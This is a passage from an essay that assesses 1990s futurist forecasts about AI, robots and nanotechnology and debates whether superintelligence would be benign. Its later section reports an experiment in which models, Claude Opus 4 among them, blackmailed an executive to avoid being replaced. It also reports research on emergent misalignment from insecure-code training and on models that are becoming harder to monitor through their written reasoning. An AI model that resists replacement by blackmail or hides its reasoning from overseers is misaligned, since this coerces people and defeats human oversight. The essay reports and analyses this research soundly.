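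Forecasters who score themselves generously also find it harder to learn from their mistakes. After rereading *Wired*'s forecasts from the 1990s, many of which have aged badly, Karpf writes in *The Curse of the Long Boom* that someone who reinterprets every failed prediction as a success will "never learn a single damn thing". Luu found the same habit in most of the futurists with poor records, who rarely examined their errors and cited a few past hits to promote their next predictions.

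### The world of 2019

In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, Armstrong (2020) repeated the exercise with a larger group of 34 people, who made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements. They rated about half the statements false, another 15% weakly false, and about a quarter true or weakly true. Armstrong had thought the 2009 result good for a ten-year forecast, but he called this one considerably worse.

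All 34 raters agreed on only five of Kurzweil's statements, and they marked all five false. These described phone calls that routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye, and artificial touch so convincing that people often prefer to meet a partner through it even when the partner is nearby. The two statements rated most accurate predicted that existing problems would continue. The highest-rated said that a human underclass would still exist, and the second that privacy would still be a political issue.

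One statement, which was barely a forecast, said that scientists would fully recognize that the brain has many specialized regions, each with its own pattern of connections. Nearly half of the assessors chose "cannot decide", and one reader objected that anatomists had known about different brain regions for centuries.

Some people who saw the results suggested that Kurzweil was right about what would happen but too early. If he was ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true in 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he thought, a prediction made in 1999 for 2019 should come true in 2039. One reader gave the first possibility a 15% chance and the second 25%.

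The errors vary too much by subject for a single delay to explain them. Another reader of the first study of Kurzweil's predictions noticed that he tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology, while his predictions about software were much better. In his 1999 book, he predicted that lattices of carbon nanotubes would be a common form of computer circuit by 2019, but manufacturers were still using silicon then. He also correctly predicted that neural networks would be in wide use, which most AI researchers would have doubted when he wrote the book.

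### Why one critic got 7%

Luu's 7% differs most from Kurzweil's own figure, but Luu scored Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions rather than the 1999 book. Luu chose the list because the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had linked to it when repeating the claim of 86% accuracy, and used the version from that time. Such a list draws on several works and probably favours striking claims over dull ones. If so, it leaves out most of the easy successes that raise Kurzweil's score in the other studies.

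| Scorer | Material | Right or mostly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, as IEEE Spectrum reported | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 of the same statements | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 105 statements for 2019 | about 24% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

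The first four rows cover the same pages of one book, so the drop from 94% to 30% comes entirely from how people divided and read the text. The drop from 42% to 24% is more informative because Armstrong ran both studies in much the same way, so most of the difference probably reflects worse forecasts.

Luu thinks Kurzweil's forecasts failed because he assumed exponential growth in almost every field and then "rounded up" the evidence to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year. At that rate, anyone then alive could in principle live indefinitely. But life expectancy was rising by only about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poor countries catching up.

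By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029. That was a delay of 18 years in a 15-year period, and at that rate the date would never arrive.

### How the 1990 book did

*The Age of Intelligent Machines* contains fewer predictions than its successor, and more of them have done well.

| Forecast in the 1990 book | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the world chess champion | By 2000 | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
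| A suitable portable computer for schoolchildren | Around 2000 | Laptops with wireless networking went on sale in 1999 |
| Translating telephones | Early 2000s | Phone apps for a few languages appeared in 2009 |
| Nearly every schoolchild has a computer | About 2010 | Late in most countries |
| Driverless cars | Well into the first half of the century | Driverless taxis carried paying passengers by 2020 |
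| An undisputed pass of the Turing test | 2020 to 2070 | Still open |

Kurzweil's chess forecast was good because he could extend a measured trend, the steady rise in chess programs' ratings as computers got faster. In the 2010 essay he remembered predicting 1998, while the chapter on the future in the 1990 book says the end of the century. He was right by either date. Earlier forecasters had no such trend to extend. The AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, as Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI* recounts, and they were thirty years too early.

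Kurzweil wrote that portable computers would become gateways to international networks of libraries and information services, and the number of people online rose from about two million in 1990 to 124 million in 2000. Admirers often credit the book with foreseeing the public internet, although Rennie showed that millions of French people were already using Minitel terminals to buy train tickets and exchange messages in the 1980s. Kurzweil's contribution was to expect such a network to spread everywhere and people to carry it with them, which many in the American industry doubted.

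Even a seemingly simple forecast, such as the one about schoolchildren, can be hard to score. The 1999 book repeated it in a weaker form for 2019, saying that a student's lack of a computer would rarely be an issue. Armstrong's assessors disagreed about that statement more than about any other.

Kurzweil's forecasts about society were less accurate than those about devices. He thought the need for cities would diminish as people learned to meet and work at a distance. Instead, the urban share of the world's population rose from about 43% in 1990 to 55% in 2018, by the United Nations' count. Although people can hold a meeting from anywhere, employers still gain from having many workers nearby, and workers from having many employers nearby.

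In 2010 he also credited the book with predicting that a wave of democracy, spread by computer networks, would sweep away the Soviet Union. The passage he reprinted as evidence is more cautious. He applied his argument that restricting information holds back an economy, and wrote that the Soviet Union would become "an ineffectual third-rate power" if it kept advanced computers from its engineers, but that it was not yet clear whether such countries could reform. This was an intelligent analysis of Soviet weakness, but he did not predict the collapse in 1991.

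The 1990 and 1999 books differ most over cars. The 1990 book predicted that driverless cars would take several decades, and they arrived somewhat sooner. In the 1999 book, Kurzweil expected self-driving cars on intelligent roads by 2009, which was far too early. He had developed the law of accelerating returns between the two books, and this theory of faster progress seems to have made his forecast for cars worse.

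### AI and Vinge's deadline

Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. At the end of 2026, AI systems can do some intellectual work that no person has managed. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the distances between points in a plane, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, May 2026).

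In other kinds of work, the best AI systems are about level with the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, set a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The teams were statistically tied, according to Ben Wilson's report in December. The professionals had led by about 20 points per question in the spring of 2025, so the AI systems had closed the gap in about a year.

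These systems do not yet meet Vinge's full standard of a mind far beyond any human at intellectual work in general, and it isn't clear that a runaway has begun. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. That is a large change, but Vinge expected a century to bring developments that would otherwise take a million years. As of 2026, his deadline is four years away, and readers can no longer reasonably dismiss his forecast as a fantasy, as they could have in 2010.

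A more exact prediction has already failed. In November 1996 a member of the Extropians' e-mail list wrote to the author of an article on molecular machines to explain that "human history ends in less than thirty years". The post, *Nanotechnology*, gives its arithmetic:

1. The brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, and the best computers of 1996 performed about 10¹². The gap is a factor of 100,000, or nearly 17 doublings.
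2. Computing power doubles every 18 months, so computers match the brain after about 25 years, near the end of 2021.
3. Machines then do the research, and the doublings speed up as in Yudkowsky's series. Starting from 18 months, they take three years in total, which gives a Singularity at about the end of 2024.

The writer rounded this to 2025. The second step was slightly too cautious, since the American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ operations per second in 2018. The third step was wrong because it assumed that a computer with the brain's power could immediately replace a researcher, and the machines of 2018 had no software that could do so. When AI began to take over research several years later, people were still running the laboratories and building the chips. Moravec based his dates on the same argument about hardware, but he allowed decades for programmers to catch up, and his timeline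 has proved more accurate.

### The bet on the Turing test

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the terms of his bet on this with Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus. The Long Now Foundation holds the bet, and the losing side will pay $20,000 to charity.

The rules are much stricter than those of most Turing tests, partly because the interviews are too long for a program to get through by changing the subject. Three judges each spend two hours interviewing the computer and two hours with each of three people. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. When the judges rank all four by how human they seem, it must also do at least as well as two of the three people.

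In 2014 the organizers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, Eugene Goostman, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil rejected the claim and published his own conversation with the program to show how poor it was. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long run of dubious announcements before a real pass. Accepting the result would not have won him his bet, because the contest did not follow the bet's rules, but he could have claimed the result as support for his forecast.

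The evidence from recent models is much stronger. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges message a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then decide which was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, judges chose it over the real person 73% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time. The trial doesn't settle the bet, because a judge with two hours could ask for more, such as a long and consistent account of a childhood.

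Neither Kurzweil nor Kapor has won their bet yet. In late 2025, forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?*, gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. Manifold's market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, stood at 60% in mid-2025. Traders there were betting on whether the Long Now Foundation would declare Kurzweil the winner, so they also had to allow for the chance that nobody would organize the full test in time. Metaculus forecasters expected an AI to pass a long, adversarial test in about May 2029, with a likely range from late 2026 to 2033.

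The test matters less than it did when the two men made the bet. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, an AI research centre at Cambridge, says that researchers largely gave up the test as a formal benchmark years ago. Kurzweil chose it because he thought a machine would need the whole range of human intelligence to pass, and would therefore be far ahead of people in many fields by the time it did. AI has already surpassed most people at mathematics and programming, though no one has yet held the test under his rules, so people will learn little new about AI if he wins.

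### Robots

Moravec understood better than most forecasters that physical work would be harder to automate than reasoning. He recalls in *The Age of Robots* that when researchers at MIT and Stanford first connected cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s, programs that reasoned about as well as college freshmen took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. They often failed, and a six-month-old child did much better. The gap remained in 1993, when two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon ranked among the hundred best chess players in the world.

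He was nonetheless too optimistic about robots. In 1993 he expected companies to be mass-producing his all-purpose "universal robot" in about ten years. The household robots that sold in large numbers after 2003 were single-purpose vacuum cleaners.

Humanoid robots are the nearest thing to Moravec's universal robot, and companies began selling them to the public only in the mid-2020s. The Chinese company Unitree put a small one on sale in 2024 for about $16,000. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household model, and told buyers that a remote human operator could guide it through chores it had not yet learned. By that measure, Moravec's first generation began about twenty years later than he predicted, though a robot that needs a person to operate it for unfamiliar tasks does not quite qualify.

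Driverless taxis are further ahead than household robots. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By the spring of 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. Driving is a narrower problem than housework, because roads have markings and rules, and a car mostly has to avoid touching things. A household robot has to handle thousands of kinds of object without breaking them. Moravec's reasoning about which abilities are hard therefore explains the order in which robots succeeded, although his dates were wrong.

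### Molecular machines

Nobody had built an assembler by the end of 2026, and the forecasts of when one would be built were the least accurate in the group. Smalley's objections did not prove that such a machine is impossible.

Drexler gave no date for the assembler in *Engines of Creation* (1986), but he wrote that people under thirty could look forward, at least tentatively, to medicine that would overtake their ageing and keep them alive until cell repair was possible. People who were 29 then are about 69 now, and medicine has not stopped them ageing. The book also made one of the best predictions of the period, that a worldwide system of linked documents would be available within about ten years. The World Wide Web reached the public within seven.

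By 1995 he was willing to give dates. The fifteenth issue of *Extropy* carried a feature called "Future Forecasts", and Reboil lists its seven contributors: Drexler, More, the computer scientists Nick Szabo and Mark Miller, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, the cryonics executive Stephen Bridge, and FM-2030, a futurist who had changed his name to mark the year he would turn 100. They estimated when people would have, among other things, indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids.

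The writer Maxwell Tabarrok later scored the seven sets of dates, and Drexler came last. He had expected that by about 2026 engineers would have complete assemblers, doctors would be reviving people from cryonic storage, and some people would have uploaded their minds. None of these has happened. If assemblers arrive by the 2050s, he will have been wrong by at most a factor of two, which someone might still call impressive over such a period. But this can't count in his favour until they arrive.

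The forecast probably failed as much on timing and order as on chemistry. Drexler's plan began with designed proteins, and AI has made that first stage much easier. Researchers can predict the shape of most natural proteins by computer and design new ones to specification. In November 2026 OpenAI reported laboratory tests of proteins that its general-purpose GPT-6.2 model had helped to design. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to *Nature*'s news report.

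A protein that sticks to a chosen molecule is useful as a medicine, but it is much simpler than the motors and robot arms Drexler envisioned for only the first stage of his plan. AI has brought that stage within reach about forty years after he proposed it, and may shorten the later ones. It has not yet produced an assembler or the tools to build one.

The three technologies have not arrived together. AI is close to the dates Vinge and Kurzweil gave, general-purpose robots are about two decades behind Moravec's schedule, and no one can extrapolate a date for assemblers.

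### How other forecasters did

One explanation for early dates is that people predict the changes they want will come within their lifetimes. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, tested this in 1993 by collecting public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds and comparing them with the forecasters' ages. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints her colleague Rodney Brooks's recollection that every date matched the forecaster's seventieth birthday.

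The pattern fits Drexler, who turned 70 in 2025. It doesn't fit Kurzweil, who forecast the Singularity for 2045, or Moravec, who forecast robots that surpass people for the same year. Both men would be 97 by then. Vinge, who died in 2024, turned 70 in the middle of his 25-year window, but the window is too wide for that to prove much.

In 2012, Armstrong and the researcher Kaj Sotala tested the idea on a larger set of 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. They found no tendency for the dates to fall near the end of the forecaster's life. Maes's sample was small. She had also asked about uploading, which, unlike human-level AI, offers the forecaster a personal escape from death, so both results could be right.

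More than a third of the forecasts put AI between 15 and 25 years ahead, whatever year they were made. A date in that range is close enough to excite people but too distant for the forecaster to have to explain a failure soon. Experts chose much the same dates as non-experts and as earlier forecasters who had already been wrong. This is strong evidence that most of the forecasts were not based on any measurement.

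Vinge and Kurzweil did better in one important respect, because they named specific years and kept to them. Vinge stood by his ten years later, and Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. According to Kurzweil, the most popular answers to a poll on the same question, at a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, were 25 and 50 years. A substantial group of experts therefore expected it around 2031, close to his date, while another large group expected it around 2056.

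Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake, underestimating progress in AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other subjects, underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still too low, and only the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, predicted that models would solve 32% of a difficult set of mathematics problems by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

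People who expected delays because earlier AI forecasts had failed were therefore wrong about these years. But Todd scored short-term forecasts about software and the companies that sell it, an area where Kurzweil's forecasts were also most accurate. Todd's result is no reason to predict earlier dates for household robots or assemblers, which have to work in the physical world.

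## Whether greater intelligence and abundance would be benign

AI has come much closer to its forecast dates than household robots or assemblers have, so the claim that the change would be good is now mostly a claim about AI. The people who made it between 1986 and 2001 gave five reasons:

- Smarter minds would be wiser. The young Yudkowsky relied on this most.
- The new minds would be us, or our heirs. Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines, and Moravec thought of machines as children.
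- Plenty would remove the causes of conflict. Drexler, Kurzweil and the Extropians all expected great wealth, though Drexler also expected terrible weapons.
- Dispersed competition would stop anyone from dominating. This was the Extropians' reason.
- Foresight would leave time to prepare defences. Drexler relied on this, and so did Kurzweil when he answered critics.

Vinge, who thought extinction possible, relied on none of these reasons for expecting a benign outcome. The reasons are also hard to reconcile. If greater intelligence brings wisdom, nobody needs to merge with machines to be safe. Drexler's defences required a group of democracies to stay ahead of everyone else, but the Extropians wanted nobody to have that kind of lead.

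Merging with machines also leaves open the main question, which is what a much smarter mind would want.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky came to the subject through Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 post, he recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library, reading a sentence about history reaching a singularity, and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996), then 17, announced his first web pages on the subject to the Extropians' list. The pages gave "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" as an interim meaning of life.

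Two weeks later another member of the list challenged Yudkowsky's confidence that superhuman minds would be ethical. He answered that people want most things for the sake of something else. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. If a tissue is within reach, crossing the room is pointless, so it is useful to ask what each goal is for. A superhuman mind would ask this about all its goals until it reached one that justified itself. Yudkowsky thought such a goal would hold for every mind, and that the machine would follow it. He therefore argued that people should not build in laws of robotics, which might get in the way.

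Asking what a goal is for exposes pointless errands, but the questions may end at a goal that has no justification, as they do with the itch. Yudkowsky saw that the goals evolution gave people had no justification, and he had no proof that justified goals existed.

By 1997 he thought he could do without one. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs the argument. Let p be the probability that something really matters. If nothing matters, every outcome has a value of zero, so

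expected value of a choice = p × (its value if something matters) + (1 − p) × 0

The last term is zero whatever anyone chooses, so it can't affect which choice is better. He concluded that people should act as if life had a meaning and, since philosophers had failed to find it in 2,500 years, build a superintelligence to find it for them. If the machine then killed everyone, he reasoned, either that was right or nothing was right or wrong.

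The argument is wrong to assign a value of zero. Doing so assumes that an outcome has value only if some argument would compel every possible mind to pursue it, so the wishes of the people who would die count for nothing. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, he later suggested that his teenage self might have been shaken by the question of whether there could be a morality that no human being would ever see a reason to accept. It is hard to say why anyone should call such a thing morality.

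Yudkowsky began to change his mind in 2000, over what he took to be a detail. He recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord* realizing that people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no ultimate meaning. One of those people was presumably Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money for a project Atkins might regret. So he set out to specify a backup morality, in case the machine found no true one. He had never before tried to describe a morality in terms a programmer could use, and the work gradually made the subject less mysterious to him.

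Within a year, Yudkowsky (2001) had made the backup his main plan, arguing in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that engineers would have to design benevolence. He still rejected laws of robotics, but now because a machine able to rewrite itself would eventually get round any rule it did not want to keep, so "if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost". He also expected the designers to make mistakes about ethics, so he cared less about giving the machine a correct list of values than about making it want to learn from people and correct its makers' errors.

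He compared the right kind of caution to an engineer's. Someone forecasting the income from a toll bridge should assume half the expected traffic, but the engineer should assume ten times as much, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. For AI this meant assuming that a machine might become superintelligent within weeks or hours, that nobody could switch it off, and that its makers had to get it right the first time.

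In 2001 Yudkowsky still wanted to go fast, but he gave that up in 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes realizing that even the best available plan could kill everybody, and that he had to stop and say "I don't know how to do this yet." By 2008 he held that nobody should build a superintelligence on what he called an interim understanding. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt.

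### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom gave the general argument against relying on a machine's wisdom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which he called the "orthogonality thesis". By intelligence he means skill at finding ways to reach any given goal.

A program could list the actions open to it, predict the result of each, and pick the one that leads to the most paperclips. Its programmers could make it more intelligent by lengthening the list or improving the predictions, but it would still choose actions by the number of paperclips they produce. It could read everything people have written about ethics and use that knowledge only to predict how they would react to its plans.

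Bostrom added that very different goals call for similar means. An agent can usually achieve more of its goal if it survives, keeps that goal and controls more resources. A machine with no hostility toward people could therefore still take the resources they need to live.

The most serious objection is that this definition of intelligence is too narrow. A mind that can reason about anything can reason about its own goals, and if some things really are good or bad, it might discover that as it would discover a fact of physics. Human behavior offers some support for this view. Natural selection shaped humans to leave descendants, yet they use contraception, and some give up meat because an argument convinced them that animals' suffering matters.

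But the people convinced by that argument usually have some sympathy for animals already, and the argument shows them what that sympathy implies. A machine without that sympathy might agree that suffering is what people call bad and still have no motivation to prevent it. It would also judge any proposed change to its goal by its current goal, so a paperclip maker would have a reason not to start caring about suffering, since it would then make fewer paperclips. To refute Bostrom's thesis, a critic has to show both that there are moral facts and that knowing them is enough to motivate any mind. Philosophers have argued about the second point since David Hume without settling it.

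The thesis, though, is about what is possible, not what is likely. Today's models learn from human writing rather than being trained toward a randomly chosen goal, so their abilities and whatever values they have come largely from the same source. This is a better reason for hope than the idea that wisdom comes with intelligence.

Experiments with recent models support both sides. Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security holes. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, which the original model never did. A little training had changed its apparent values without making it less capable, much as one would expect from Bostrom's argument. But the bad traits appeared together, which suggests that such models learn whole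 characters from human writing. Engineers may therefore not have to specify decency one rule at a time, though the experiment also suggests that a decent character is easy to spoil.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether models act on the moral principles they can state. Researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of e-mail at an invented firm. In one version, the model learned that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these figures don't predict how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Some models, however, wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong and then did it anyway.

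METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published in October 2026, is the best recent outside judgement of the danger. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or to its success in training good values, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The young Yudkowsky expected machines to become safer as they became more intelligent, but if METR is right that people are fairly safe for now mainly because the models' abilities are limited, that safety will shrink as the models improve.

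Researchers are also becoming less able to check AI systems by reading their written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning.

### Whether plenty would keep the peace

Bill Joy, who later became the best-known critic of these hopes, once expected abundance too. He found *Engines of Creation* calming when he read it in the mid-1980s, because he felt he did not need to stay up all night working on problems that nanotechnology would eventually solve.

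People do fight less over things that everyone has, but many wars have causes that cheap goods don't remove, such as disputes over who rules a territory or whose religion is true, or a government's fear of its neighbour. World output per person grew nearly fivefold during the twentieth century, but two world wars took place in the same century. Drexler pointed out that factories able to make almost anything cheaply could also make weapons cheaply.

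The wealth also has to reach people, and Moravec described how it might not. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes a passage from Moravec's later book *Robot* about the land bridge that joined North and South America. Within a few thousand years, northern mammals had displaced almost all the southern marsupials. In the same way, Moravec wrote, robot companies in a completely free market would compete with one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He expected governments to prevent this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robot industries and using the proceeds to support people.

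Suppose a household spends $20,000 a year, half on manufactured goods and half on housing and energy. Robots cut the price of the goods by 90%, but robot companies compete for land and energy, which triples the household's housing and energy costs. The same purchases now cost $31,000, so the household is poorer, and it may also have lost its wages. The market that the Extropians trusted can therefore produce great wealth and leave people without a share of it, unless they own something the robot companies need or a government steps in.

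The effects measured so far are much milder. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in October 2026 that call centres around the world employed 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. The fall followed more than ten years of growth and began in rich countries as chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. But the industry's association in the Philippines told The Straits Times that its members had added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

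In 1990 Kurzweil expected displaced workers to move to new tasks and earn higher incomes. Many displaced call-centre workers have found new tasks, but so far most of them have not seen their incomes rise. Call centres are only one industry, but a large one, and they employ people in countries that would find it hard to tax an American AI company.

### Joy and mass destruction by individuals

Joy's alarm began in a hotel bar at a technology conference, where he heard Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle argue about whether people would merge with robots. Kurzweil gave Joy part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it was published. Joy was already familiar with nanotechnology, but physicists had persuaded him that it would not work soon. In the summer of 1999 a physicist friend told him that molecular electronics had become practical. Joy now thought that by 2030 computers could be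 a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the time. He reread Drexler and was dismayed by how little he remembered of the chapters on danger.

Joy's essay appeared in *Wired* the next April. It mainly argued that new technologies would let more people cause mass destruction. To build a nuclear bomb, a country needed rare materials, secret knowledge and large facilities. Joy thought that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would need only knowledge, which anyone can copy, and he called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". An engineered germ or a molecular machine can also make more of itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

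The argument most weakens the hope that dispersed competition would keep people safe. If each person able to start a deadly epidemic has a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in a given year, 1,000 such people would cause one epidemic every 10,000 years on average. Ten million would cause one every year, even though each person is no more likely to start one. Spreading power widely protects against a tyrant, but it increases the number of people who have to behave well. Yudkowsky made the same point about machines in 2001, when he advised designers to assume that one unfriendly AI among millions could do severe harm.

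Joy argued for relinquishment, which meant giving up research that was too dangerous, and with it some kinds of knowledge. He rejected Drexler's active shields because a shield strong enough to protect the biosphere might attack it, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He also rejected escape into space, because most people would stay behind. He noted that even Kurzweil, the optimist, gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through".

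Joy knew that countries would have to check on one another, which Vinge had not discussed. He admitted that if commercial laboratories were inspected, companies would lose some secrecy and everyone would lose some privacy. His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the international treaty of 1972. That treaty is a poor model for verification because it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for nearly twenty years. The 1993 treaty on chemical weapons is a better model. Its inspectors had confirmed by 2023 that every stockpile declared by its members had been destroyed, although Syria used chemical weapons after joining.

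### The replies to Joy

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, said he often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible, but he disagreed with Joy about how much to give up. He argued that the whole trend towards smaller devices led to nanotechnology, so no one could cancel it like a single project. A ban on the field would drive it underground, where only the least responsible people would develop it.

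He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, in which researchers would agree not to build machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Under a scheme devised by Ralph Merkle, a machine that did need to copy itself would have to fetch the instructions from a secure central computer, so its owners could stop it by withholding them. This is a sensible precaution against accidents, but it does nothing about someone who wants to cause harm and leaves the safeguard out.

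For that case Kurzweil relied on defence, with computer viruses as his test. Defenders had kept up with them, despite early fears that they would destroy computer networks, and he put the damage at well under a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers. To the objection that computer viruses don't kill anyone, he replied that people took them lightly for that very reason, and would respond much more intensely to a lethal threat.

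The Covid-19 pandemic later tested this reply. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators approved the first vaccines that December, faster than ever before. The response was as intense as Kurzweil had predicted, but the World Health Organization estimated about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Learning from the first attack works better for computers, which users can restore from backups, than for diseases, whose first outbreak may cause most of the harm.

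Max More was less conciliatory in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised them wealth, health and military power, and that if only responsible people did, they would disarm themselves. He argued that open societies should develop the technologies faster, so that they would understand the dangers before anyone less careful did. He shared Kurzweil's hope that people would merge with intelligent machines, and borrowed the software industry's slogan "embrace and extend".

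More also thought relinquishment was wrong because it would delay cures for ageing and disease, which were already killing people. That delay would do real harm, and Joy gave it little space. But More also wrote that he might not choose relinquishment even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because he found mere survival inadequate. Someone who reasons like this can welcome the new technologies without believing that they are safe, so his enthusiasm is weak evidence that they are. He also dismissed genetic engineering as an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, but judging by the next 26 years, he was wrong to rank nanotechnology above biology.

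In 2001 Yudkowsky sided with More on whether a ban could work. He objected to Joy's constant use of "we", arguing that a humanity united enough to give up AI could more easily end world hunger, and suggested that Joy try the idea on nuclear weapons first. He also expected computers to keep getting cheaper until a lone programmer could build what governments had forbidden. He now supports a halt because he thinks the alternative is worse, but the difficulty of making one work remains. It is smaller for now than he expected, because training a leading model still takes an enormous number of specialized chips, which are easier to track than individual programmers.

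Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes another objection, from the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos. He said that people still can't agree on whether the car was a good thing, so they can hardly judge in advance which inventions to forgo. This is true, but it counts equally against anyone who is sure that the inventions will be good.

### What both sides left out

John Seely Brown, who directed Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid, who studied the social side of technology there, argued that Joy and the optimists shared a mistake, which they called tunnel vision. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) wrote that both sides predicted a technology's path without accounting for governments, courts, customers and protesters. They also criticised both sides for counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million",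 as if the first step made the rest easy.

Brown and Duguid (2001) gave nuclear power as an example in *Don't Count Society Out*, a longer version of their argument. They recalled a physicist who predicted in 1940 that uranium would soon heat homes and power cars, and experts who in 1974 expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, when there were about 100. Protest, regulation, accidents and cost had got in the way. Genetically modified food was facing similar obstacles as they wrote. One company had earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with the contamination it caused.

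Brown and Duguid also doubted that anything could copy itself without limit. A replicator needs a suitable environment, and people can change the environment, as they did to control disease with sewers, quarantine and hand-washing. Malthus made this error about population. His arithmetic implied 256 times as many people by 2000, but there were about six times as many. Brown and Duguid added that exaggerated fears also do harm, as Malthus's did by helping to justify cruel treatment of the poor.

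Brown and Duguid's argument is a good correction to Joy's picture of a world with "no brakes". It applies to the optimists too, because a cure or a cheap source of energy also has to get past regulators and win over the public. But the nuclear example only partly supports the argument. Society slowed the power stations, which were large, visible and commercial, much more than it slowed the weapons, which nine countries now have. The social pressures that Brown and Duguid describe work best on companies that need customers, so they would do less to restrain the people Joy feared most, who don't need any.

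Their technical judgement has also aged badly. They treated the danger from intelligent machines as remote because, they wrote, computer science was still about as far as ever from a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old. They were right that society responds to warnings, but how well it responds depends on how much time it has, and they thought it had plenty.

Joy thought the nanotechnology breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was likely within 20 years, but it had not come by 2026. His argument now applies mainly to biology, with AI supplying the knowledge. Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Of 153 beginners working in a real laboratory, those with help from AI models did not complete the core tasks significantly more often than those without. Handling cells and equipment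 takes practice, so Joy was wrong to say that knowledge alone would be enough, at least for beginners using the models of that time. Later models are much stronger. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as capable enough to need the safeguards it reserves for models that could help with known chemical and biological weapons.

### Today's optimists

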